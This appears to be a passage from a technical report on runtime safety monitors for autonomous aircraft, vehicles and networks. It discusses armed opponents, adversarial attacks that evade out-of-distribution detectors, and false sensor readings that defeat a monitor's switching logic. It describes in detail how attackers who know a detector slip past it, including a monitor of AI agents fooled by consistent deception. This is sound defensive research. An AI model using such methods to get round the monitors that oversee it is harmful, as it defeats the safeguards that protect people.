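DARPA intends the resulting agents for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which carry no pilot. In July 2023, AI agents flew an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie during a three-hour flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* says the flight used a "multi-layer safety framework". On such aircraft, software or a remote operator has to do the safety pilot's job, and a remote operator can do it only while the radio link works.

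## What changes when the hazard is an armed opponent?

Runtime assurance is unusually well suited to preventing ground collisions. The terrain is mapped before takeoff, does not move and does not adapt to how aircraft avoid it. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls. One maneuver, the roll and pull-up of Auto GCAS, is nearly always right, and the danger passes within seconds. Emergencies are rare, and a cockpit recording can show afterward whether an intervention was necessary, as it did after the save over Arizona.

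Most of this changes when the hazard is an armed opponent. Friendly aircraft fall between stationary hazards and armed opponents, because they move but their pilots also want to avoid a collision.

### Friendly aircraft share their plans

The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) began as a joint US-Swedish program in 2001. *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance System for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Sundqvist and Persson, 2002) explains that the system relies on planned escape maneuvers because a computer can predict a maneuver it will fly itself better than it can predict what a pilot will do next. Each aircraft broadcasts its planned escape path, with a margin for its wingspan, navigation error and prediction error. Pilots can fly as they like while these paths stay clear of one another. If two paths are about to conflict, both aircraft automatically fly their escapes.

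In a simulated head-on encounter at Mach 0.8, the aircraft began their escape maneuvers 1,050 meters apart, about two seconds before they would have collided, and missed each other by 69 meters. Eight pilots then flew 150 simulator runs, and the system prevented every collision.

*Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version with nine maneuvers. Seven combine a bank angle with a 5 g pull, one pushes the nose down, and one continues what the pilot was doing. Each aircraft considers three at a time, so four aircraft have up to 3⁴ = 81 combinations to compare. If two aircraft meet nearly head-on, the software rules out left turns so that they cannot turn into each other.

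The system can also track aircraft that do not share their plans, but it has to extrapolate their paths and allow for not knowing what their pilots intend. A fighter at Mach 0.8 that suddenly pulls 9 g will be about 175 meters from the position predicted by a straight-line forecast after two seconds, and more than 800 meters from it after 4.5 seconds, the length of the system's forecast. Training rules let fighters come as close as 500 feet (152 meters), so a margin that covered every possible turn would constantly interrupt practice.

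An enemy could also exploit rules designed for friendly aircraft. Auto ACAS does not intervene between aircraft in close formation, which it identifies by their short distance and low closing speed, so it would treat an opponent who approached slowly enough as a wingman. This is an inference from the design. Turner and colleagues built the system for combat training, where most of the Air Force's midair collisions had happened, and wrote that operational missions would not require it.

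The National Interest's *The U.S. Air Force Wants to Make Deadly Supersonic Mid-Air Crashes History* reports 19 test flights with two aircraft and one with three. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the test squadron was working in 2016 on a system that combined Auto ACAS with Auto GCAS.

### Which conditions survive

| Condition | Ground | Friendly aircraft | Armed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
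| The hazard's position is known | On a map | Shared by data link | Fails: the opponent can hide until firing |
| Its motion is predictable | It does not move | Escape paths are shared | Fails: the opponent tries to defeat predictions |
| It does not learn | Yes | It follows agreed rules | Fails: the opponent studies earlier flights |
| The aircraft's own dynamics are known | Yes | Yes | Survives unless the aircraft is damaged |
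| One maneuver is nearly always right | Roll and pull up | The best of nine | Fails: the answer depends on the weapon |
| The danger ends within seconds | Yes | Usually two or three | Weakens: another missile may follow |
| Interventions are rare | Yes | Yes | Fails in combat |
| Others can judge them afterward | From recordings | From recordings | Weakens: a miss can have several causes |

An attack on two F-16s over Yemen in March 2025 shows several of these differences. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Life or Death Over Yemen* (2026), Houthi forces left their radars off until they had a missile ready, so the pilots had 15 to 20 seconds of warning. The Houthis fired six missiles in about 15 minutes, and one passed an estimated 30 feet from a jet's nose. The pilots' squadron recorded 22 engagements with missiles and antiaircraft guns in 9,000 flight hours, or one every 410 hours.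 By comparison, the Air Force's whole F-16 fleet had about 2.6 ground collisions a year before Auto GCAS.

US officials never fully worked out how the Houthis tracked the aircraft. That makes it hard to judge a maneuver even afterward, because a miss could be due to the pilot's turn, a decoy or a fault in the missile.

### A pull-up can expose the aircraft

A low-flying aircraft uses hills and the curve of the Earth to hide from radar. Over flat ground, a radar antenna 10 meters high can see an aircraft at 200 feet from about 45 kilometers away, and one at 2,000 feet from about 115 kilometers. A pull-up that prevents a ground collision may therefore reveal the aircraft, and may also bring it within range of other weapons. Cold War pilots called the airspace between 500 and 5,000 feet "No Man's Land" because of the threat from guns and shoulder-fired missiles, according to Air & Space Forces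 Magazine.

Terrain-following systems, which automatically fly an aircraft close to the ground, have long faced this tradeoff. MiGFlug's *Terrain-Following Radar* describes systems that climbed whenever they detected a fault, to avoid a crash, even though climbing exposed the aircraft to enemy radar. In AGARD's *Guidance and Control Design Considerations for Low-Altitude and Terminal-Area Flight* (1978), a NATO conference volume, D. Sweeting explains that with more redundancy, the aircraft can avoid having to climb after a first failure. Sweeting's basic design would have had a defect about every 50 flight hours. If every defect forced a climb, the aircraft would leave cover that often, so redundancy can help it stay hidden as well as safe.

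The danger from exposure depends on which defenses are nearby. War on the Rocks argues that Tornado strike aircraft were hit because they attacked heavily defended airfields, not because of their altitude. Auto GCAS has a map of the terrain but not of missile launchers, so it cannot compare the risk of hitting the ground with the risk of being shot down. Its pull-up is still probably right in most cases. When less than a second remains, doing nothing means almost certain death, while exposure only makes an attack more likely. A precautionary climb after a sensor fault is harder to justify, because the aircraft may not be about to hit anything.

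### Sometimes no maneuver guarantees escape

Stopping can keep a vehicle safe from a wall, but not from an obstacle that chases it. Suppose a hostile vehicle can accelerate at 1.5 m/s², while the vehicle from the earlier examples can accelerate away at only 1 m/s². If both start at rest 8 meters apart, the hostile vehicle catches up in less than six seconds. A gap of 800 meters delays the collision to about 57 seconds. If the chase can continue indefinitely and neither vehicle has a top speed, no starting gap is large enough, so the safe set is empty.

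Real missiles run out of fuel. If the hostile vehicle's motor stopped after 20 seconds and it then coasted without slowing down, it would catch the defender from up to 150 meters away but no farther. A safe set would then exist, but its size would depend on how long the motor runs, which the defender may not know.

The mathematics of pursuit has the same limits. *New strategies for some pursuit-evasion differential games with Gronwall-type constraints* (2026) counts an evasion as successful only if it works against everything the pursuer is allowed to do. Its proof assumes that the evader has at least as much control available as the pursuer, an assumption that a fast, agile missile can easily break. *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* (2015) considers an aircraft attacked by one missile and defended by another. It guarantees the aircraft's survival only from certain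 starting positions, which it calculates, and only if the aircraft and defender both act optimally.

Without a guaranteed escape, a Simplex monitor has no verified fallback to switch to, but a maneuver may still improve the odds of survival. One of the pilots over Yemen turned hard, as a last resort, toward the missile, which passed just under the jet's left wing. Software might learn to choose such maneuvers well, but engineers would have to judge it by how often it works, since they could not prove that it always does.

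### The enemy can anticipate a fixed fallback

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers prefer a simple, predefined fallback because they can verify it in advance and pilots trust it more easily. But an enemy who knows the maneuver could aim where it will take the aircraft. An enemy could also provoke the maneuver, for example by forcing a jet toward the ground and waiting for the pull-up. Both dangers are inferred from the design rather than from documented attacks.

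The risk grows with the duration of the maneuver. Auto ACAS usually acts for only two or three seconds, so an enemy could exploit it only with a weapon already on its way. The backup maneuver that Singletary and colleagues used on the X-62A is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction is shorter. At 250 meters per second and a 60-degree bank, the full turn would take about 46 seconds, but the jet would rarely fly all of it because the filter blends in only part of the turn.

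Choosing the fallback at random would make it harder to predict, but the system would have to act earlier. In the 60-degree dive from the earlier examples, a 4 g pull-up needs about 730 feet more than a 5 g one. A system that might choose either would have to start about a second earlier, in time for the weaker pull-up. That would use up most of the 1.5 seconds that pilots tolerate, before any allowance for errors in the map or the predicted path.

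The system could instead choose at random among only the maneuvers that would still work. It would not have to intervene earlier, but it would have few maneuvers to choose from. In a popular design described by Hobbs and colleagues, the system waits until the last available maneuver is about to become impossible. By then only one option is left, and an enemy who can calculate it knows what the aircraft will do.

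Randomizing also leaves less test evidence for each maneuver. If the 1,670 successful test recoveries of Auto GCAS had been split equally among nine maneuvers, the upper bound on each maneuver's failure rate would be about one in 62, instead of one in 560, at the same 95 percent confidence. Friendly aircraft would also need to know which maneuver was coming. Auto ACAS could broadcast the random choice in advance, but then an enemy who could read the data link would know it too.

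### Guaranteeing only what the enemy does not control

A more modest approach is to guarantee safety only from hazards that the enemy does not create: terrain, the limits of the airframe, collisions with friendly aircraft, and geographic boundaries. The guarantee would not cover surviving a missile or winning a fight. It would still be valuable in combat, because a pilot dodging missiles at low altitude may lose track of the ground.

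The X-62A filter tests are good evidence that such limits are practical. The filter kept the jet within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, but the g-force went past its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g because the jet responded slightly after each command. Designers can allow for this overshoot by setting the filter's limits slightly inside the real ones. The filter's model also left out wind, and the tests included no enemy trying to exploit the limits.

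Under this approach, a safe aircraft may still fail its mission. The approach also keeps engineers from calling a tactic a safety guarantee when it only usually works.

### When the two kinds of hazard interact

The division is harder to maintain in flight, because an enemy can affect hazards that it does not create. Over Yemen, the F-16s were already heading home with only the fuel planned for the return. Ten minutes of hard turns, some on afterburner, left them far short of fuel, and a tanker crew had to fly closer to enemy territory to refuel them. A fallback that saved fuel by forbidding the afterburner could have left the pilots unable to dodge the next missile, even though running out of fuel looks like an ordinary hazard that a monitor could guard against, like draining the rover's battery.

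Evasion may also disable the ground protection. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that Auto GCAS not start an automatic recovery when the aircraft is too slow or its angle to the oncoming air is too steep. These rules prevent a pull-up that the jet could not fly safely. A hard turn away from a missile costs speed and steepens that angle, so a jet could lose its protection near the ground when its pilot is busiest. This is an inference from the requirements, not a reported accident.

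Geographic limits can help an enemy too. Some countries near Yemen restricted flights through their airspace, which forced US aircraft onto roundabout, sometimes predictable routes. *Life or Death Over Yemen* notes that predictability increases risk, although it does not attribute the March ambush to these routes. A geofence that an enemy knows about could also make an aircraft more predictable, because it shows where the aircraft will not go.

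An enemy can also attack the means of avoiding a hazard. Sweeting wanted a terrain sensor that would not reveal the aircraft and could not be jammed, and terrain-following radar did not meet that requirement. Auto GCAS avoids revealing the aircraft by using a stored map, but it still needs the aircraft's position. If jamming cuts the data link between friendly aircraft, the Swedish design for Auto ACAS widens the margin around the silent aircraft to allow for more uncertainty. The wider margin protects against a collision but makes unnecessary maneuvers more likely.

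So the approach limits what engineers promise, but it does not determine which hazard should take priority. Auto GCAS leaves part of that decision to the pilot, who can cancel a recovery or switch from the normal mode to one for low flying, which has smaller margins and gives less protection.

An uncrewed aircraft needs a rule for whether avoiding the ground takes priority over evading a missile. If avoiding the ground always comes first, the proof remains valid, but the enemy knows what the aircraft will do. If a missile threat can override ground protection, the software has to estimate that threat, and it could fly the aircraft into a hill if the estimate is wrong.

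## Can perception monitors detect inputs an enemy has chosen?

An opponent can also attack the information a monitor relies on. If a neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images, a wrong estimate misleads both the monitor and the primary controller. Engineers therefore add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each image is, and the fallback takes over when the score passes a threshold. Such detectors work reasonably well on images that are unfamiliar by accident, but an enemy who knows the detector can usually evade it.

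### Scoring an image as unfamiliar

Researchers call an image *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike the training data. The simplest way to recognize one is by the network's confidence. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, then converts the logits into probabilities. If even the highest probability is low, the image may be unfamiliar. The *energy score*, −log Σ exp(z), combines all the logits *z* and keeps information that the probabilities lose. Logits of 10 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −8, but their energies are about −10 and −2. The image with the higher energy is treated as less familiar.

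Other detectors measure distance in *feature space*. A network reduces an image to a list of features before classifying it, and the detector can compare that list with those of the training images. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) describes one method that must search 1.28 million stored lists for every new image. A third approach uses *reconstruction error*. A separate network learns to compress and rebuild the training images, and it usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly.

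Disagreement between separately trained networks is another clue, because they tend to differ more on strange images than on familiar ones. A version that needs less computation applies one network to several copies of the same image. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to 25 copies and measure how much the score varies.

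None of these scores comes with a threshold. *Conformal anomaly detection* sets one by comparing the new image's score with the scores of ordinary images set aside for calibration. The *p-value* is the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If the detector raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 5 percent or less, it will flag at most about 5 percent of ordinary images, even if the score is poor at identifying anomalies. This holds only if new ordinary images are distributed like the calibration images.

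At 20 images per second, a 5 percent rate means one false alarm a second. Karsai and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence over several p-values:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ εp^(ε−1) dε.

*M* works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. A single p-value of 0.5 brings *M* to 0.64 and a single one of 0.02 brings it to 2.9, but ten p-values of 0.02 in a row bring it to more than a million. The bets are fair only if the p-values are independent, but consecutive camera images are not independent of each other. To handle this, Karsai and colleagues either generate several random variations of each image or use a short window and treat the images in it as interchangeable.

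The calibration can also go out of date. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested detectors on 96 combinations of data and networks. Detectors calibrated on training data to flag 10 percent of ordinary inputs actually flagged 19.4 percent.

Updating a detector while it runs can make it worse. Some detectors store inputs that look unfamiliar and compare later inputs with them. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, over 90 percent of the stored examples were ordinary. Balachandran proposes storing an example only if it passes a test against a fixed reserve of data. This limits the contamination even when an enemy chooses the inputs, but it doesn't improve detection.

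### Why a good average means little

The most common measure of a detector is *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector reaches 100 percent, and random guessing gets 50 percent. The other usual measure is the *false positive rate at 95 percent detection*, the share of familiar images the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones.

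AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones that would cause constant alarms. In Gursoy and Mansard's standard attack tests, TriScore had an AUROC of 62 to 72 percent. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of ordinary images, TriScore caught only 6 to 13 percent of the attacked ones.

Both measures also depend on which unfamiliar images the researchers collected. A detector that misses 1 percent of them will miss about 1 percent of similar images that it meets by chance, but an enemy can search beforehand for an image it misses and use that image every time. Averaging over attacks has the same weakness. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the mean of six conditions, five with attacks and one without, but an enemy would use whichever attack works best.

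### Attackers who know the detector

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misread it. Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore for attacks that leave one score normal but disturb another. It combines energy, the disagreement between the network's outputs on flipped and cropped copies of the input, and an estimate of the smallest change in the features that would alter the decision.

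They tested it on four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The attacker had full access to the classifier and the detector and could change each color value by at most 4/255, about 1.6 percent of its range. The table shows how many of the 2,000 test images the classifier misclassified without the detector raising an alarm, when its threshold was set to flag 5 percent of ordinary images.

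| Classifier | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

The best-protected classifier became the worst. All three scores come from the same network and the same image, so one well-chosen change to the image can bring all three into the accepted range. Keeping the detector secret may not help much, because images made to evade TriScore also evaded five other detectors at least 99 percent of the time. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, likewise found that attacks on one detector often worked on others of similar design.

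Detectors based on feature distance can fail just as completely. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), one such detector caught every altered image in a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Once the attacker took the detector into account, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. Another detector appeared to resist the attack only because its badly set threshold flagged 77 percent of ordinary images.

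Stoica and colleagues tested the opposite problem, in which the attacker makes an unfamiliar image look familiar. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the plain confidence score was 58 percent when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.8 percent of its range, and under 4 percent when the limit was 3.1 percent. An AUROC that low means the altered images nearly always scored as more familiar than real ones.

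Stoica and colleagues' defense, ROSS, takes the median score of the noisy copies and adds a bonus for images that already look familiar and have stable scores. With a little noise, its AUROC was 91 percent without an attack and 19 percent under the strongest attack. With the recommended amount, it was 85 and 54 percent, and with heavy noise, 59 and 50 percent. Adding noise therefore reduces accuracy on ordinary images and, under the strongest attack, only brings ROSS close to chance. These attacks targeted the underlying score. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS itself and found it weaker.

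An enemy may also want to make ordinary images look unfamiliar, since every false alarm switches control to the fallback. A defense that helps against this attack can still fail against attacks that hide unfamiliar images. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches small changes to each image for the lowest confidence score, because confidence in unfamiliar images drops more easily. In tests by Stoica and colleagues, one version of this method had an AUROC of 56 percent against attacks that caused false alarms but 11 percent against attacks that hid unfamiliar images.

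Some defenses keep some ability to detect anomalies under attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 55 to 67 percent on three datasets of industrial photographs against an attacker who accounted for every part of the defense.

Earlier results were similar. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten published detectors, and many of them failed even when the attacker did not know which defense was in use.

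### What the theory rules out

A detector trained only on familiar inputs has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs it must recognize. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that no algorithm can learn to recognize them in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. They also identified cases in which learning is possible, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style.

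Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples. Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two kinds of input. Any input closer than that to a training example must be familiar, and the detector can reject everything else. With enough examples, it rejects few familiar inputs.

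Unfamiliar inputs that occur naturally may differ clearly from ordinary ones, as a snowstorm does from a sunny road. An enemy can remove that gap by starting with an ordinary image and changing it slightly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice partly because benchmarks contain "average-case" samples.

Balachandran gives a limit for detectors that recalibrate themselves on new, unlabeled data. Suppose 5 percent of inputs are attacks that resemble the strangest 10 percent of ordinary inputs. The attacks and those ordinary inputs together make up 14.5 percent of all inputs. Without labels, the detector can't distinguish this mixture from a harmless change in conditions, under which it may flag only 10 percent of inputs. It can therefore catch at most 10/14.5, or 69 percent, of the attacks.

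Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, connects detection with a problem that researchers have studied for longer. Suppose a detector protects a classifier against every change up to size ε, which means that the system either rejects the altered image or classifies it correctly. Tramèr shows how to build from it a classifier that needs no detector and is correct for every change up to ε/2:

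1. If the detector accepts the altered image, use the classifier's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, so the system's answer for that image must be correct. The reverse construction also works, so the two problems are equally hard apart from the factor of two and the computing time.

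This gives a way to check published claims. If a detector protects 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images against changes of 8/255, it implies a classifier that is right on 90 percent of them against changes of 4/255. The best known figure for such a classifier was about 79 percent. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any in existence.

One objection is that the search would take far too long in practice, so an efficient detector might exist even if no efficient classifier does. Tramèr replies that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. Tramèr also counts a false alarm as a failure, so the argument deliberately does not rule out a detector that catches every attack but raises many false alarms.

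### Catching every attack within a bound

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, build that kind of detector. They use the *margin* *q*, the gap between the highest class score and the next. They also need a limit *L*, the *Lipschitz constant*, on how fast the network's output can change as the image changes. An attack has to use part of its budget ε to reach the boundary between two classes, so it cannot get far past it:

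q(altered image) ≤ √2·Lε − q(original image).

The detector does not have the original image, but the original's margin cannot be negative. Flagging every image whose margin is below √2·Lε therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever method produced it. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a network designed to have L = 1. The budget is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in color values, which run from 0 to 1.

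| Budget ε | Margin that triggers an alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 100% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 100% | 95.0% |

Protecting against larger attacks makes the system more conservative, as a larger disturbance bound does. At a budget of 1.0, the vehicle would brake for 19 of every 20 ordinary images.

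Most networks have no usable value of *L*, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each image. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this version caught every attack within the budget in the main tests, but the formal guarantee covered only 62 to 82 percent of them. Checking whether the guarantee covers a particular attack requires the original image, so a vehicle could not check this while driving. Attackers who took the detector into account got past it in at most 2.8 percent of attempts on ImageNet.

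At a budget of 0.5, retraining the classifier on attacked images cut the false alarm rate from 93.6 to 32.2 percent while the detector still caught at least 99 percent of attacks.

The detectors are also slow. The two basic ones that estimate *L* took 0.19 and 0.42 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics processor, while Zhang and colleagues put the limit for driving at tens of milliseconds. A car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour would cover about 5 to 12 meters before a detector finished.

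### Stickers, lights and false echoes

These experiments altered digital images, usually by very small amounts. Zhang and colleagues cite a sticker on a stop sign as an example of the danger, but a sticker can change a small area as much as the enemy likes. A change of one pixel from black to white has a size of √3, or about 1.7, which exceeds the largest budget they tested on color images. A black-to-white patch of 10 by 10 pixels, about 0.2 percent of a standard ImageNet picture, has a size of 17.

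A bound on the area of a patch fits such objects better than a bound on total change. CrossCert, a 2024 method that Zhang and colleagues cite, uses cross-checking to guarantee that it detects patch attacks. An enemy can still use a sticker larger than the bound allows, but people will notice it more easily.

An attacker who interferes with the sensor itself faces no natural limit on pixel changes. A strong light aimed at a camera may produce an image unlike anything in the training data. A detector should recognize that easily, but the vehicle still loses its camera. False echoes in a *lidar*, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, may be harder to detect. If they form the outline of an ordinary car, the scene is false but familiar, so there is no reason for an unfamiliarity score to rise.

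### Other sensors and more time

TriScore's three scores failed together because they all used the same image. A check against a different kind of sensor is more independent, since altering a camera image does not change a radar reading. TaxiNet's preferred monitor used GPS velocities instead of images for this reason. If the camera network puts an obstacle at 16 meters and the radar puts it at 8, the vehicle can brake without determining which is wrong. This works only when both sensors measure the same thing, so radar can check the distance to a stop sign but not what is printed on it.

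Checking over time also makes an attack harder. An object that misleads the network from only some distances or angles makes the estimated position jump, and a model-compliance monitor can detect that. But an object that works from every angle produces a smooth, consistent error, which the monitor may miss. An enemy who knows how a detector accumulates evidence could also try to keep each image ordinary enough that the total never reaches the threshold.

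### What the fallback needs

The fallback needs a limit on the probability that the monitor misses an attack in the time available. The vehicle 8 meters from the obstacle at 3.5 meters per second has 1.875 meters to spare. If a false image makes it hold its speed, a collision becomes unavoidable in just over half a second. A camera that takes 20 images per second provides ten images in that time, or fewer if the brakes respond slowly. Engineers would have to show that, for every attack within stated limits, the probability that the monitor misses it in all ten images is acceptably small.

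If the detector had an independent 75 percent chance of catching an attack in each of ten images, it would miss the attack in all ten about once in a million attacks. But an object that gets past the detector once will probably do so again for the same reason. In the worst case, ten images are no better than one, and the detector would need a miss rate of one in a million on a single image to do as well.

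Conformal calibration limits false alarms rather than missed attacks, so it does not provide this bound. Certified detection provides it within the budget, but only for a network whose *L* is known. The faster of the two detectors that estimate *L* has only a partial guarantee. It takes 0.19 seconds per image, so it could finish only two images in half a second.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that contracts for perception software specify its response time, its uncertainty and the conditions in which it is reliable. Such a contract could also specify the missed-detection bound and the attacks that the bound covers. If engineers cannot justify a bound, the safety rule should not depend on the detector. The vehicle could instead limit its speed according to the radar distance and use the camera network only for decisions that cannot cause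 a collision.

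## Can a monitor work when an enemy controls some of its sensors?

A monitor can use radar to detect a false camera image only if the enemy doesn't also control the radar. Suppose a vehicle has three identical, error-free speed sensors, and an enemy controls one of them. If two read 3.5 meters per second and the third reads 2, the true speed is 3.5, because the two sensors the enemy doesn't control always agree. With only two sensors, readings of 3.5 and 2 show that one is false but not which one. Better software would not help, because the readings could be the same whether the true speed is 3.5 and the enemy controls the second sensor, or the true speed is 2 and the enemy controls the first.

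If an enemy controls up to *q* of a monitor's identical sensors, the monitor needs *q* + 1 sensors in total to detect a false reading and 2*q* + 1 to find the true value. The same numbers apply when a sender repeats a message so that the receiver can correct errors. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) proves that working out a system's state from attacked sensors is equivalent to correcting errors in a code.

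### Sensors of different kinds

When sensors measure different things, what each one measures matters as well as how many there are. A distance sensor also gives the vehicle's speed, because the monitor can calculate it from how fast the distance shrinks, but a speed sensor can't give the distance.

A state is *observable* if the readings over time determine it. A system is *k-sparse observable* if its state stays observable after any *k* sensors are removed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the general rule that, when sensors have no noise, a monitor can recover the exact state despite *q* false sensors if and only if the system is 2*q*-sparse observable.

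The factor of two arises because the monitor has to choose between explanations that may treat different sensors as false. Suppose two states each fit the readings from all but at most *q* sensors. Then both states fit the readings from all but at most 2*q* sensors. If those remaining readings are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

A vehicle with two distance sensors and three speed sensors fails this test even for q = 1, because removing both distance sensors leaves the distance unknown. If one distance sensor reads 12 meters and the other 6, and both readings decrease at the measured speed, the monitor can't tell which is right because the speed readings are consistent with both. Adding a third distance sensor would solve the problem, but adding more speed sensors would not.

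Filters like Tan and colleagues' can work with less, because they need only a command that is safe in every possible state. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* shows when this can be done. If the system is only q-sparse observable, the readings leave a finite number of possible states, such as the two distances above. Otherwise, an attacker can make the number infinite. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) avoids listing the possible states, which saves time but changes the primary controller's commands more than necessary.

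### When can the switch rely on its readings?

Yasser Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* applies the rule to the decision to switch controllers. (The paper's "safe set" is this report's constraint set, and its "recoverable set" is this report's safe set.) The main theorem covers an ordinary monitor, which does not intervene until the state has left the trigger set. The enemy may also influence the primary controller. If the readings have no noise and the switch acts at once, such a monitor keeps the system inside the constraint set against every attack on *q* sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

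One direction of the proof is short. If the condition holds, the monitor can work out the true state, so the usual Simplex proof applies.

The proof of the other direction constructs an attack. If the condition fails, some change in the state changes the readings of at most 2q sensors, and the enemy controls half of them. Suppose the vehicle with two distance sensors is 6 meters from the obstacle at 3.5 meters per second, already too close to stop. The enemy adds 6 meters to the first sensor's reading, so it reads 12 while the second reads 6. Either the first sensor is wrong and the distance is 6 meters, or the second is wrong and the distance is 12. At 12 meters, the vehicle would be well inside the trigger set, where an ordinary monitor must not intervene. Since the monitor can't distinguish the two cases, it doesn't intervene at 6 meters either, and the vehicle crashes.

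This attack works only if the primary controller can bring the system into the hidden state. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, it could do so only with three or more actuators.

### The simulated radio network

Al-Eryani's example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts load among six radio cells arranged in a ring. The monitor has eight measurement channels. Six rely on reports from phones, and an enemy can influence those reports cheaply by bringing its own phones. The other two are counters inside the base stations, which a phone cannot forge.

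The number of false channels that this network tolerates depends on the safety rule.

| Loads that must stay within limits | False channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| Every cell | 1 |
| One particular cell | 2 |
| Two cells on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| Three cells | 1 |
| The total across all cells | 3 |

A narrower rule can help because the monitor needs only the part of the state that determines whether the rule is at risk of being broken. The vehicle with five sensors can't tolerate a single false one if it has to stop before an obstacle. If the only rule were a speed limit, it could tolerate two, because each sensor gives the speed and the three correct readings would outnumber the two false ones.

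The gain depends on the network. In 32 simulated networks of different shapes, a rule about the total load raised the tolerance in 78 percent of cases, and a rule about single cells did so in 56 percent. Neither rule helped in networks shaped like a one-way chain.

Trusted channels made a bigger difference. With a third counter, the network tolerated two false channels if the enemy could corrupt any of the nine. If the enemy could corrupt only the six phone-based channels, the network tolerated all six being false, because the three counters determine the state by themselves and the monitor can ignore the rest. For the braking vehicle, one accurate distance sensor that the enemy can't corrupt would be enough.

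The position of the counters mattered as well as their number. The network tolerated two false channels when two counters were in neighboring cells, but only one when they were as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani warns that another network might reverse this result, so engineers have to calculate where to put trusted sensors.

A digital signature does not make a channel trusted in this sense, because a phone can send an authentic, truthful report about congestion that its owner caused on purpose. The monitor then receives the real state and correctly switches to the fallback, but the fallback may be too weak to handle the congestion. In the simulation, the fallback could handle two extra sessions per control period but not five.

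Monitors that evaluate a group of AI agents by comparing their messages have no trusted channel. Al-Eryani tested one that scored five agents by how well their reports agreed. The monitor reduced an agent's score from 1.00 to 0.02 when that agent alone was wrong. When an attack deceived the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network became badly overloaded.

### Forcing the fallback

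The theorem applies only to monitors that wait until the state has left the trigger set. A more cautious *set-valued* monitor computes every state that fits the readings and switches if any of them lies outside the trigger set. Without noise, the true state is always among them, so the monitor always switches when the true state is outside the trigger set, however few sensors it has.

Al-Eryani compared five monitors under an attack on more channels than the network could tolerate. A cell's load may deviate from its target by at most 1.

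| Monitor | When the fallback took over | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one possible state, which the enemy selects | Never | 52.9 |
| Fits one estimate to all readings | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Switches as soon as the possible states disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Set-valued | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Set-valued, with an outdated estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 |

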